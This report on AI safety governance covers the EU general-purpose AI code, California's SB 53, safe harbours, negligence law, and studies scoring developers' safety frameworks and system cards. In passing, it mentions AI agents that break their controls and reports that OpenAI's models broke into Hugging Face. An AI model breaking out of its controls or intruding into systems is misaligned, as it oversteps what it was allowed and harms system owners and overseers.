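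Outside testing continues after release, when signatories must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model and to the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the "similarly safe" exception applies. Signatories may not retaliate against evaluators who test responsibly, and normally may not delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days. Evaluators later set similar terms for themselves in AEF-1, but signatories have also promised these terms to the AI Office.

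### What signing changes

Signing the code does not prove that a company obeys the law, and the chairs wrote into its objectives that even following it is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. Only harmonised standards bring a presumption of conformity, although a paper by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes that as the code's benefit. Article 55 lets providers rely on a code only until a harmonised standard is published, so the code is temporary, at least in theory.

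The Act required a check that the code covers the legal duties, and the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, found it adequate at the start of August 2025. Since the 2026 amendments, the Commission makes this assessment itself, after taking "utmost account" of the Board's opinion. Companies that follow an adequate code benefit because the Commission will focus its enforcement on whether they keep to it, according to BCLP's *Racing towards the August 2025 EU AI Act compliance deadline*. A signatory can therefore expect officials to ask about known steps, and it can raise questions of interpretation in a Signatory Taskforce that the AI Office chairs.

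This enforcement policy appears in a separate document, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), which came out eight days after the code. The code covers what a provider should do, while the guidelines mostly cover who counts as a provider and for which models. They also explain how to estimate training compute from chip usage or the model's design. Under the guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider only in exceptional cases, roughly when the modification uses more than a third of the computing that went into the original.

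The guidelines also cover older models. Providers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance, and Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) notes that providers need not retrain a model where that is not feasible. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them (Freshfields, *EU AI Act unpacked #27*).

A company that does not sign the code has to show the Commission "alternative adequate means" of meeting the same duties. The guidelines suggest that it compare its measures with those in the code and explain the gaps, and warn that it may receive more requests for information. Much of the code therefore serves as a benchmark even for companies that did not sign it, since they would probably have to explain why any different method is as good.

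### Who signed and who refused

In September 2026 the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The Safety and Security chapter applies to fewer of them, because many of the smaller signatories do not have a model with systemic risk and need only meet the duties that apply to every general-purpose model.

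xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it has to show in some other way that it meets the Act's duties on transparency and copyright. The company said that it supported AI safety but that other parts of the Act and the code would harm innovation, and it called the copyright provisions overreach. Google signed everything, though its president of global affairs, Kent Walker, warned that the rules could slow AI development in Europe and expose trade secrets.

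Meta refused to sign the code. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, announced the decision in July 2025, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty for developers, went far beyond the AI Act and would hold back the development and use of frontier models in Europe. Meta was still absent from the Commission's list of signatories in September 2026, as were the Chinese developers Alibaba and DeepSeek. Little can be inferred from absence alone, since a company does not have to explain why it has not signed.

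### Too much or too little?

The industry objection has some basis in the law. Article 55 does not mention outside evaluators, risk tiers, safety margins or forecasts of when a company will reach the next tier. A recital mentions independent external testing, but only "as appropriate". The Act provides even less support for free access for outside researchers after release. Kaplan's complaint about uncertainty also has some merit, because a signatory makes many detailed promises and still has no guarantee that the Commission will find it compliant.

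Supporters of the code can reply that a duty to assess and mitigate risk means little if a company may release a model whatever the assessment shows. Many of the steps were also not new to the industry. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares the safety measures in the third draft with passages from leading companies' public documents. These passages show what the companies had promised, not necessarily what they did, but they make it harder to argue that the measures are unworkable. Meta itself had promised at the Seoul summit in 2024 to set thresholds for severe risks and, in the extreme case, not to deploy a model whose risks it could not keep below them. So on safety testing, the objection seems stronger when it concerns who may impose such steps than when it concerns the steps themselves.

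Civil society groups made the opposite complaint. The Future Society, a think tank that took part in the drafting, objected that companies had too much say over which risks they would consider and that regulators would get key information too late. The code's terms support much of this criticism. Each company defines its own risk tiers, chooses its safety margin and judges whether the risk is acceptable. The AI Office does not approve releases in advance, and it may receive the full Model Report three weeks after the public has started using the model.

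Defenders of this flexibility usually argue that fixed thresholds would soon be out of date and that nobody yet knows enough to set them well. That is a fair argument against writing a figure such as 50% into the code, but it does not explain why the AI Office should have to wait for the full report. The discretion is also limited, because a company has to justify its criteria in writing, and the AI Office can ask for its evaluation records and more samples of the model's answers. A lenient company would therefore leave evidence, but to act on it the AI Office needs staff who can tell a weak test from a strong one, and it has to be willing to challenge a developer whose model is already in use.

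## How does voluntary guidance come to be relied on?

The safety frameworks expected under the EU code began as voluntary company policies. Anthropic published the first one in September 2023. By January 2026 California had made such documents compulsory for the largest frontier developers, and the EU had made them part of the easiest way to comply with the AI Act. Courts, customers and insurers can also come to rely on guidance without legislation.

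### The safety framework, 2023 to 2026

Anthropic (2023) said its Responsible Scaling Policy drew on a framework that Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, was developing with ARC Evals, the team that had tested GPT-4 and later became METR. It also mentioned government proposals in the UK, the EU and the US. The policy's "AI safety levels" loosely followed the US biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs, so a model with more dangerous abilities needed stronger safeguards. Under one threshold, a model that succeeded at 50% of a listed set of tasks would count as showing early signs of being able to replicate itself. Anthropic promised to pause training or delay a release whenever its safety measures fell behind its models.

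Anthropic wanted others to copy the policy, and said in its announcement that it hoped to inspire policymakers, non-profits and other companies. That autumn the British government recommended a similar approach. Anthropic welcomed this in *Responsible Capability Scaling* and called on all frontier developers to adopt such policies. OpenAI published its own in December 2023. Google DeepMind followed in May 2024 and was the third company to do so, according to the commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. By 2026, 11 companies had followed Anthropic, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI).

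At the Seoul summit of May 2024, 16 companies turned the idea into a joint promise. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), reproduced in AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, names no company's policy but has a similar outline of thresholds, tests, safeguards and a promise to stop. Under the new wording, companies would set thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable", and would refrain from developing or deploying a model only "in the extreme". They could also define the thresholds by estimated risk, safeguards or context instead of a model's abilities. DSIT, the British science and technology department, announced that companies would take advice on the thresholds from trusted actors, including their home governments "as appropriate".

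The signatories also promised to take emerging best practice and international standards into account. Little of either existed in 2024, and much of the best practice came from the companies themselves. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) page shows that more organisations had joined by 7 February 2025, days before the frameworks were due at the Paris summit.

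The EU code of July 2025 made capability thresholds a requirement again, since signatories must define measurable tiers based on what a model can do. METR, which had helped to inspire the first company policy, wrote a template framework with sample language for companies to show to a regulator. The template followed the third draft of the code, and METR updated it in August 2025 for the final text.

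California's *SB 53*, which became law in September 2025, states in its findings that major developers had already made safety frameworks "an industry best practice", but that not all of them reported enough. According to Tech Policy Press, the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, had revised it to fit an expert working group's report more closely. *Toward a Federal Framework*, by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, compares state bills up to June 2026 and finds that the most demanding ones failed, while modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. Voluntary policies may therefore have limited what legislators could pass as well as given them a model.

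SB 53 requires a large developer to describe how it "approaches" thresholds and safeguards, but it is weaker than Anthropic's 2023 policy because it contains no duty to pause. However, the law defines catastrophe more broadly. Anthropic's policy gave thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as an example, while SB 53's definition starts at more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

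| Text | Who sets the thresholds | What the developer must do if safeguards are not enough |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy, 2023 | Anthropic | Pause training or delay release |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Each company, with government input "as appropriate" | "In the extreme", not develop or deploy the model |
| EU code, 2025 | Each company, using measurable capability tiers | Hold back, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary |
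| SB 53, 2025 | Each company | Whatever its own framework promises |
| OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, 2026 | OpenAI | Not deploy the model without further safeguards |

### Two documents per company

When SB 53 took effect in January 2026, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for the law and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. OpenAI did much the same in May. It described its older Preparedness Framework as still the foundation of its approach, and said the new framework applies parts of the older one to meet legal requirements (OpenAI, 2026).

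SB 53 penalises a large developer that fails to comply with "its own frontier AI framework", which presumably means the document it writes to comply with the statute. If so, a company that broke a separate voluntary policy would violate the statute only if it had also misled people about its risks or how it managed them. Companies would therefore have some control over which of their promises the state can enforce.

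When Anthropic introduced its compliance framework, it argued that SB 53 would stop companies from quietly abandoning their commitments. The law did not stop Anthropic from publicly rewriting its own voluntary policy soon afterwards, in February 2026. Anthropic (2026) said the new version kept what had worked and made the company's decisions more transparent. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. GovAI thought it better to be honest about constraints than to keep promises the company would not follow, but worried that others would use the change as an excuse.

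The legal deadlines seem to have led companies to publish more. The *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published or updated fuller frameworks as US and EU deadlines approached. It also found that the frameworks sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits and clear authority for decisions.

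### The standards clause in SB 53

SB 53 requires a framework to describe how the developer approaches "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". The clause names no standard, does not define industry consensus and does not require the developer to adopt anything. A developer could arguably comply by writing that it had reviewed ISO/IEC 42001 and the Frontier Model Forum's reports and decided to use neither in its capability tests.

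Because the law requires large developers to comply with their own frameworks, the state attorney general can enforce a promise in a framework such as "we test according to X". "Our tests are informed by X" is much harder to breach, so careful lawyers have a reason to prefer it.

*Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), a paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that agencies should be able to start formal standard-setting and hold companies to the resulting standards. That would close the gap, but in 2025 there was no standard for frontier testing that California could have named. Naming a general management standard instead might have encouraged developers to treat it as sufficient.

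In two places SB 53 does accept other documents in place of its own requirements. A developer that puts the required information about a new model in a system card does not have to publish a separate transparency report. The law also has an optional route for reporting serious incidents:

1. California's Office of Emergency Services designates a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent to the state's.
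2. A developer declares that it will follow that document.
3. The state treats the developer as compliant to the extent that it meets the document's standards.
4. If the developer falls short of them, it violates California law.

A voluntary federal guideline could become binding on the developers that choose it. The federal practices of October 2026 on AI agents that break their controls could become binding in this way only if their reporting standards were comparable to California's, which normally allow 15 days and require disclosure within 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk.

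In a letter of August 2025, OpenAI (2025) urged California to adopt a broader version of this, treating a developer as compliant once it signed the EU code or made a safety agreement with a relevant federal agency. The enacted law rightly omits such a rule, because a signature shows only that a company has made a promise. Anthropic (2025) endorsed the bill, SB 53. OpenAI had lobbied against it but a year later wanted the law to go further, according to Fortune (2026). One expert told the magazine that going further might also hinder OpenAI's competitors. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Lehane (2026), describes the laws of California, New York and Illinois as steps towards a common national baseline.

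### Safe harbours

A safe harbour gives a company some legal protection if it follows certain guidance. In American AI laws, that guidance is usually the AI Risk Management Framework, which NIST published in January 2023. The framework is voluntary and meant for any organisation that builds or uses AI. It groups the work under the headings govern, map, measure and manage. Because it is about running an organisation, it gives little help with designing a test for biological weapons risk.

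Texas has the clearest example of a law that relies on voluntary guidance. Its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, prohibits a short list of deliberate abuses, such as developing AI to encourage self-harm. A company has a defence if it finds its own violation through an internal review and substantially complies with NIST's companion guide for generative AI or another recognised framework. Written policies alone would not be enough. The defence is of limited use to a frontier developer, because the prohibitions depend on intent and do not cover careless capability testing.

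Colorado's AI law of 2024 would have given NIST's framework a larger role. It would have required companies to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by AI systems that help decide matters such as jobs and loans. A company that found and corrected a violation could have defended itself by showing that it otherwise followed NIST's framework, ISO/IEC 42001 or an equivalent. Legislators delayed the law's start from February to June 2026, then replaced the law that year with a narrower one on automated decisions. The replacement appears to omit the defence, so a company that adopted the framework to qualify for it probably gained no legal protection in Colorado, though it may still have improved its practices.

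Supporters of safe harbours point out that these protections encourage companies to adopt guidance without forcing them all to use the same method. The main objection is that a legislature may grant protection for following a text that does not address the harm in question. If a state protected frontier developers from claims about catastrophic misuse because they followed NIST's general framework, it would reward good organisation even if nobody had tested the model properly.

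### Reasonable care in court

Guidance can affect a lawsuit even when no statute mentions it. In a negligence case, the injured person usually has to show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care. Few judges or jurors know how much testing is reasonable for a frontier model, so either side can offer published guidance as evidence of what is reasonable.

Suppose a criminal uses a model to attack a hospital, and the hospital sues the developer. The hospital could show that the developer ignored the International Network's advice to record and improve elicitation. The advice would help to prove that people in the field knew of the precaution and thought it practical. The developer could respond that it followed the Frontier Model Forum's reports and tested as much as its competitors did. Under the usual American rule, the court would treat both the guidance and the industry's practice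 as evidence, but not as conclusive proof.

The classic authority is *The T.J. Hooper*, a 1932 decision by a US federal appeals court. Two tugs lost their coal barges in a storm off the Atlantic coast. Neither tug had a working radio receiver, so their crews missed weather warnings that led other tugs to take shelter. Their owner argued that tug companies did not generally supply radios. Judge Learned Hand held the owner liable anyway, reasoning that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting a useful device.

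Hand later gave a way to think about this in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A defendant is careless if the burden of a precaution, *B*, is less than the probability of the harm, *P*, multiplied by the size of the loss, *L*:

*B* < *P* × *L*

Suppose another month of elicitation would cost a developer $300,000 and cut the chance of a $2 billion cyberattack by one in 1,000. The expected saving is $2 million, so the developer should do the work even if no competitor does. In practice, nobody can say with much confidence whether the reduction is one in 1,000 or one in a million, and at one in a million the saving falls to $2,000. This uncertainty is a reason for a court to give weight to guidance, which may be the best available evidence of what informed people thought worth doing.

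The *T.J. Hooper* rule is awkward for developers that measure themselves against each other. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) allows the company to consider the abilities and safeguards of other publicly available models when deciding whether a risk is acceptable. Google DeepMind reasons that if a rival's model is equally capable and has few safeguards, releasing its own probably adds little risk. That may be true, since an attacker who already has an equally good tool may gain nothing from a second one. But if every company reasons this way, the least careful one lowers the standard for all of them. In 2023 Anthropic explicitly rejected this comparison to avoid a "race to the bottom".

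A developer that complies with SB 53 can still be sued for negligence, because the statute adds its duties to those in other laws and preserves existing rights and remedies. A developer's own framework could also count against it, because many US courts let jurors consider a company's internal rules, though breaking one does not by itself make a company negligent. No court appears to have decided what reasonable care requires of a frontier developer, so it is uncertain how much weight any of these texts would carry.

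### Contracts, certificates and insurance

Buyers can make guidance binding by writing it into a contract, as the Pentagon did with cybersecurity guidance from NIST, the US standards agency. NIST wrote Special Publication 800-171 as recommended security requirements for organisations that hold sensitive but unclassified government information. The Pentagon then put the document into its contract terms and gave suppliers until the end of 2017 to implement it. NIST has no power to penalise anyone, but a supplier that ignored the requirements could lose business or face a claim for breach of contract.

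An agency that buys a frontier model could use NIST's testing guides in the same way, but the contract would need precise wording. A clause requiring tests "in accordance with" a dated version of AI 800-2 gives both sides a specific document to check the tests against, whereas "consistent with industry best practice" leaves room for dispute over what the industry does. Federal contracts can also limit state law, because SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal body.

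Customers can rely on a certificate instead of examining a supplier themselves. Anthropic hoped its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate would give partners and the public further assurance about its commitment to safety. A bank's purchasing department can ask for the certificate without knowing anything about capability tests, but will learn little from it about how dangerous a model is.

Insurers can charge less to companies that follow guidance, or refuse to cover those that do not. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that launched in 2025, arranges cover for AI agents that pass tests against its own standard, AIUC-1. This works best for common, modest losses, such as an agent giving a customer a wrong refund. Insurers have almost no claims history for the disasters that SB 53 describes, and a loss of several billion dollars could exceed a developer's cover. Insurance may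 therefore do more to spread guidance among companies that use AI than among those that train frontier models.

### What developers cite, and for what

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic cite many outside texts in their current documents, but only some of the citations commit the companies to anything. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers both SB 53 and the EU code. Anthropic keeps a public list of its voluntary commitments.

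| Developer | Outside text | How the developer uses it | Does it commit the developer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | ISO/IEC 42001 and NIST's AI Risk Management Framework | They "inform" its approach | No |
| OpenAI | METR's proposal for scaling policies | Its approach "draws on" the proposal | No |
| OpenAI | ISO 27001, on information security | Its security programme is "aligned with" the standard, and it reports certification | Yes, while it keeps the certificate |
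| OpenAI | Appendix 2.2 of the EU code | Decides whether a report on a "similarly safe or safer" model needs an update | Yes, to a defined test |
| Google DeepMind | British guidance of 2023, METR's index, Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies, Frontier Model Forum reports | They belong to a "broader conversation" that informs its framework | No |
| Google DeepMind | Security levels from RAND, a US research organisation | Its new security level for misuse risks builds on one of them | Partly |
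| Anthropic | Seoul commitments and the G7 code of conduct | Lists them as related commitments | Yes, but only as public promises |

The verb a company uses usually shows whether anyone could prove that it had not followed the guidance. Nobody could show that OpenAI had failed to be "informed" by ISO/IEC 42001. But a certifier can withdraw an ISO 27001 certificate, and the AI Office can check whether a model meets the conditions in Appendix 2.2. OpenAI also promises a remediation plan if it finds that it has not followed the code. Google DeepMind's use of RAND's levels falls between these cases. The company can approve a model that has the recommended level of security, but it can also approve one whose protection it judges adequate for another reason, such as matching the protection others give to similar models.

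A definition may also change when one document borrows it from another. SB 53 counts deaths and serious injuries towards its threshold of more than 50 people, while OpenAI's definition of systemic risk mentions more than 50 "fatalities" and leaves out injuries. This may not matter legally, because OpenAI elsewhere uses "systemic risk" to include catastrophic risks as California defines them. Still, an employee relying only on the shorter definition could miss a risk that the law covers.

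The documents differ even where they seem to share a method. A model reaches OpenAI's second tier for chemical and biological risk if it gives novices meaningful help compared with the tools available in 2021. That baseline doesn't change when competitors release dangerous models, whereas Google DeepMind can take those models into account when deciding whether a risk is acceptable. Both companies would describe their approach as capability thresholds followed by safeguards, so a regulator who read only the headings might think they agree more than they do.

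### When citation helps and when it misleads

Citation is useful when it points to a method that others can apply. If two developers used the same RAND security level, a reader could see which attackers each was preparing for and compare their protection. The EU code's test for similar models works in the same way. A small developer also saves time by adopting a tested procedure instead of inventing one, and an outside evaluator can learn it once and use it with several companies.

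Safety frameworks have gained authority differently. Google DeepMind cites Anthropic, OpenAI, METR's index of company policies and the Frontier Model Forum, which Google helped to found. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) calls the frameworks "an essential tool" for managing severe risks responsibly. OpenAI credits METR's proposal, which also inspired Anthropic. California then made the companies' practice the basis of a legal finding. Most of the citations lead back to a few companies and one non-profit, so the number of citations is not good evidence that many independent bodies have examined and approved the frameworks.

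The frameworks' spread shows that companies find them workable, but not that they are effective. The chain of citations contains no evidence that the thresholds are in the right place or that the promised safeguards would be ready in time. Anthropic recognised part of this problem in 2023, when it noted that the highest biosafety levels deal with pathogens that exist, while its own higher levels dealt with systems nobody had built. The missing evidence does not make the frameworks wrong, and METR's early involvement gave them an origin partly outside industry.

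Relying on drafts can also cause errors. A company could cite AI 800-1 as "NIST guidance" without mentioning that it is still a draft. A developer that kept using METR's older template would be preparing for a version of the EU code that never took effect.

Even a finished text can change after someone cites it. Google DeepMind's footnote of April 2026 links to Anthropic's page of policy updates without naming a version. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had reached version 3.4 by July. Anyone who follows the link to see what informed Google DeepMind's framework may therefore read a version newer than the footnote.

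## Do developers do what the guidance says?

Outsiders can only partly answer this question, because most records of how a developer tests and releases its models stay inside the company. Researchers have instead scored companies' published safety frameworks, system cards and accounts of promises kept. By these scores, the frameworks commit companies to far less than risk managers in aviation or nuclear power would expect, and system cards often omit the information readers need to check a test.

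### What the frameworks promise

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI scored the frameworks that 12 companies published after the Seoul summit. They gave each company 0 to 100% on each of 65 criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them with safeguards and security, and governance. Firm wording such as "we will" scored higher than loose wording such as "we may consider".

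Overall scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. OpenAI scored 33%, and eight of the 12 companies scored 20% or less. The scores are low partly because the criteria were meant to be aspirational. But a company that copied the best existing passage on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median, so most companies could promise much more using only passages that already exist.

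The weakest area was analysing and evaluating risk, where even the companies' best passages combined would score only 39%. No company stated how much risk it would accept as a combination of severity and probability. OpenAI defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but did not say how likely that harm would have to be before it became unacceptable. No company scored above 10% on measurable targets for its safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum share of attacks that may get through.

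Other gaps were nearly as wide:

- No company scored above 10% on looking for kinds of risk that nobody had yet listed.
- The median score for measures against loss of control was 6%.
- All 12 scored zero on promising not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings.
- Seven scored zero on internal audit, and only Anthropic described an executive risk officer in any detail.

Companies did better on who decides whether a model goes ahead and by what criteria, where ten of the 12 scored at least 50%.

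Two companies rewrote their frameworks during the study, and both lost points. In February 2025, xAI's text committed the company to outside testing of its safeguards. By August, xAI had removed that commitment and changed "would" to "may" in several places. Google DeepMind replaced the names of three internal councils with "appropriate governance function". Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for these changes, though a company can tighten its internal practice while simplifying its public text.

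Like METR's comparison of company policies, the scores record promises without judging how good they are, so a developer that set its danger threshold far too high would still get credit for having one. A company may also break its promises. xAI released Grok 4 without a model card (another name for a system card), although it had promised in its framework to share evaluation results. The paper also discloses a conflict of interest, as SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi that came third with 24%.

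The study also predates the current rules. Anthropic's 34% is for its voluntary policy of May 2025, not the February 2026 rewrite or the compliance framework it wrote for SB 53. Nobody appears to have published scores for the 2026 frameworks against SB 53 or the final EU code, so it is unclear, for example, how well companies have addressed SB 53's clause on using standards.

### Whether companies kept their White House promises

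In 2023 the Biden White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined in 2024. They covered red teaming, information sharing, protection of model weights, rewards for people who report flaws, watermarking, public reporting, research on risks to society, and work on problems such as climate change. Though now mostly of historical interest, they are the best-studied case of companies making specific promises to a government.

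*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) splits the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scores 16 companies on them, using evidence from the companies' own publications up to the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80% and Google at 77%. Apple, which had signed only five months before the cutoff, scored 13%.

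Some of these points were easy to earn. Watermarking had the highest average, 92%, partly because half the companies made no models that produce sound or images and so had nothing to watermark. All 16 companies earned a point for joining a forum that shares safety information because they belonged to the US AI Safety Institute's consortium. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with the government.

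The lowest scores were for protecting model weights, where 11 companies got zero. The paper gives the average score on this commitment as 17% in its abstract and 22.9% in its results, but the company scores it reports fit only the lower figure. A zero means the researchers found no public evidence that the company had kept the commitment, and a company has good reasons not to describe its security in detail. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything. The zeros therefore show mainly that the public cannot tell whether these companies kept the commitment on model weights.

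Wang and colleagues blame the design of the commitments for this. They recommend that governments ask each company for precise promises suited to its role and, perhaps six months later, for a report on what it has done. A report would help, though the company would still be describing its own conduct.

In 2024, *MIT Technology Review* asked the first seven signatories how they had met the commitments, and all but Inflection replied. The magazine found more progress on red teaming and watermarking than on sharing information and public reporting, which broadly matches the scores.

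### What system cards leave out

Readers of a system card need to know how testers arrived at a score such as 40%. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), by Tegan McCaslin and colleagues, is a standard for reporting benchmark tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Its 28 criteria cover the threat a test represents, how testers built and scored it, how they drew out the model's abilities, the results, comparison with human performance, and interpretation. Developers can use it as a checklist before they publish, and outsiders can use it to judge the published report.

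Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the STREAM standard to three system cards from spring 2025: OpenAI's for o3, Anthropic's for Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's for Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three came out before STREAM, so the developers could not have followed it. Of the 23 criteria the researchers counted, eight were fully met by at least one card and another eight were partly met by at least one.

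Individual tests scored lower. One of OpenAI's o3 tests at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to it, and another met 8 of 22. Anthropic's best-reported test met 11 of 23, and Google DeepMind's met 5 of 19. None of the cards gave an example question, a full account of elicitation or the results that would have changed the developer's conclusion. Without the elicitation details, a reader cannot tell whether the testers tried hard to draw out the model's abilities or made little effort, like the first team in the hacking example.

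One of the o3 tests shows why such details matter. In SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, a model has to find the problem in a laboratory procedure. OpenAI used an easier version, in which the model picks one correct answer from a list, and reported 59% for both o3 and its predecessor, o1. The card noted the format but did not explain its effect on the result. SecureBio later ran the harder version it recommends, in which the model has to pick out every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. Both models had probably reached the ceiling of the easier version, which hid the improvement.

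Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added scores for human experts, the model beat them on three of the six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. The virology comparison favors the model because the experts took a harder version of the test. Even so, someone deciding on a release would draw very different conclusions from a comparison with experts than from one with earlier models.

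The sample is small, and the researchers chose three of the most detailed cards available, so other companies' reporting was probably worse. Their impression is that system cards have become more detailed over time. All three researchers had helped to write STREAM, so they were judging developers by their own idea of good reporting. But they sent their assessments to the companies' safety teams and considered any objections before settling the scores.

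### The proposal to the NeurIPS conference

Missing details matter more when a company uses a test to argue that a release is safe. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) argue in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* that safety claims about frontier AI have the largest consequences and the weakest supporting material. They want NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference, to correct this in the papers it publishes. The table gives three of their examples.

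| Claim | What an outsider needs to check it | What is usually missing |
|---|---|---|
| The model refuses 94% of harmful prompts | The prompts, the scoring rules and the model version | The prompts, the instructions to raters and the reason for the threshold |
| An outside red team found no added weapons risk above the threshold | The test procedure, its scope and the reason for the threshold | The procedure and the reason for the threshold |
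| The model poses low risk to critical infrastructure | The scope, method and scoring, and the raters' qualifications | A clear method and independent access |

These are the researchers' judgements of typical practice, not counts from a sample. They also cite the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, a Stanford project that gave developers an average score of 40 out of 100 and found that no major developer adequately reported how far test questions overlapped with training data. Their most telling case is Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview of April 2026. Anthropic published a technical report and a risk assessment, and the UK AI Security Institute ran its own tests, but key parts of the risk assessment remain redacted and outsiders still cannot reproduce the safety results.

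Under the proposal, authors would list every safety claim in a paper, along with the version of the model they tested, the test conditions and the remaining uncertainty. They would then place each claim in one of three tiers:

1. **Public:** anyone can obtain the prompts, code and scoring rules and rerun the test. This is the default.
2. **Controlled:** publishing the material would be dangerous, so a confidential panel or approved auditors examine it and readers get a summary.
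3. **Restricted:** not even a panel can see the material. The authors may mention the claim as context but may not use it to argue that a model is below a danger threshold or fit for release.

The developer whose model solved 40 of 100 hacking tasks could claim that the model was below its danger level only if it published the tasks and prompts or let a panel see them. Either step could reveal that the first team's elicitation was weak.

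The first year would require only the list and five extra questions on the conference's author checklist. In the second year, a panel of five to seven academics and staff from government AI institutes would try out confidential review on at most five papers. The third year would add labels on accepted papers, as well as penalties up to rejection without review.

Companies might respond by publishing elsewhere, but Vishwarupe and colleagues argue that companies submit work to NeurIPS because peer review gives it a standing that a corporate report lacks. That may be true of research papers, but developers usually justify a release in a system card, which no conference reviews. The proposal would cover those claims only if a company also wanted to publish them at NeurIPS. Reed and colleagues make a similar suggestion for system cards, in which a developer that cannot publish its elicitation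 methods could show them to an independent party, who would publicly vouch for them.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's Index is broader than the other studies. Its summer 2026 edition graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. Some of that evidence concerns how models behave, such as results on Stanford's safety benchmarks. Seven academics and campaigners graded each domain, weighting the indicators as they saw fit, and the institute averaged their grades. The institute's website had no later edition in early December.

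Anthropic came first with C+, ahead of OpenAI and Google DeepMind with C and Meta with D+. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud got D-, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Grades were lowest for existential safety, meaning preparation for AI that could threaten humanity's survival, where no company got more than D+. The institute also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if a model approached a danger limit.

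Letter grades exaggerate some differences. OpenAI has fallen from C+ to C since the winter edition, but its average of 2.28 was only 0.02 short of a C+. The institute keeps the individual grades confidential, so readers cannot tell whether the panel mostly agreed or whether one strict grader pulled the average below the cutoff.

The Index also rewards companies for things other than safe conduct. The information-sharing domain gives credit for answering the institute's own survey, signing the EU code and endorsing a 2025 public statement on superintelligence. Z.ai has not published a safety framework but still got a D- for one, largely because of the Chinese rules it has to follow.

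A company can get a good grade for testing without testing safely. OpenAI got the highest grade for risk assessment, a C+, because it ran a broad set of tests and used outside testers, but its models broke into Hugging Face that July.

### How far the scorers agree

| Company | Framework score (Stelling and colleagues) | Framework grade (Future of Life Institute) | Overall grade (Future of Life Institute) | White House score (Wang and colleagues) |
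|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | B- | C+ | 80% |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ | C | 83% |
| Meta | 21% | C- | D+ | 67% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C | C | 77% (Google) |
| Microsoft | 18% | Not graded | Not graded | 73% |
| Amazon | 18% | Not graded | Not graded | 67% |
| xAI | 16% | D | F | Did not sign |
| Nvidia | 16% | Not graded | Not graded | 50% |
| Cohere | 8% | Not graded | Not graded | 43% |

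The scorers agree fairly well on the order of the companies. For the eight companies with both a framework score and a White House score, the rank correlation between the two is about 0.86, where 1 would mean an identical order. Anthropic and OpenAI are the top two in every column.

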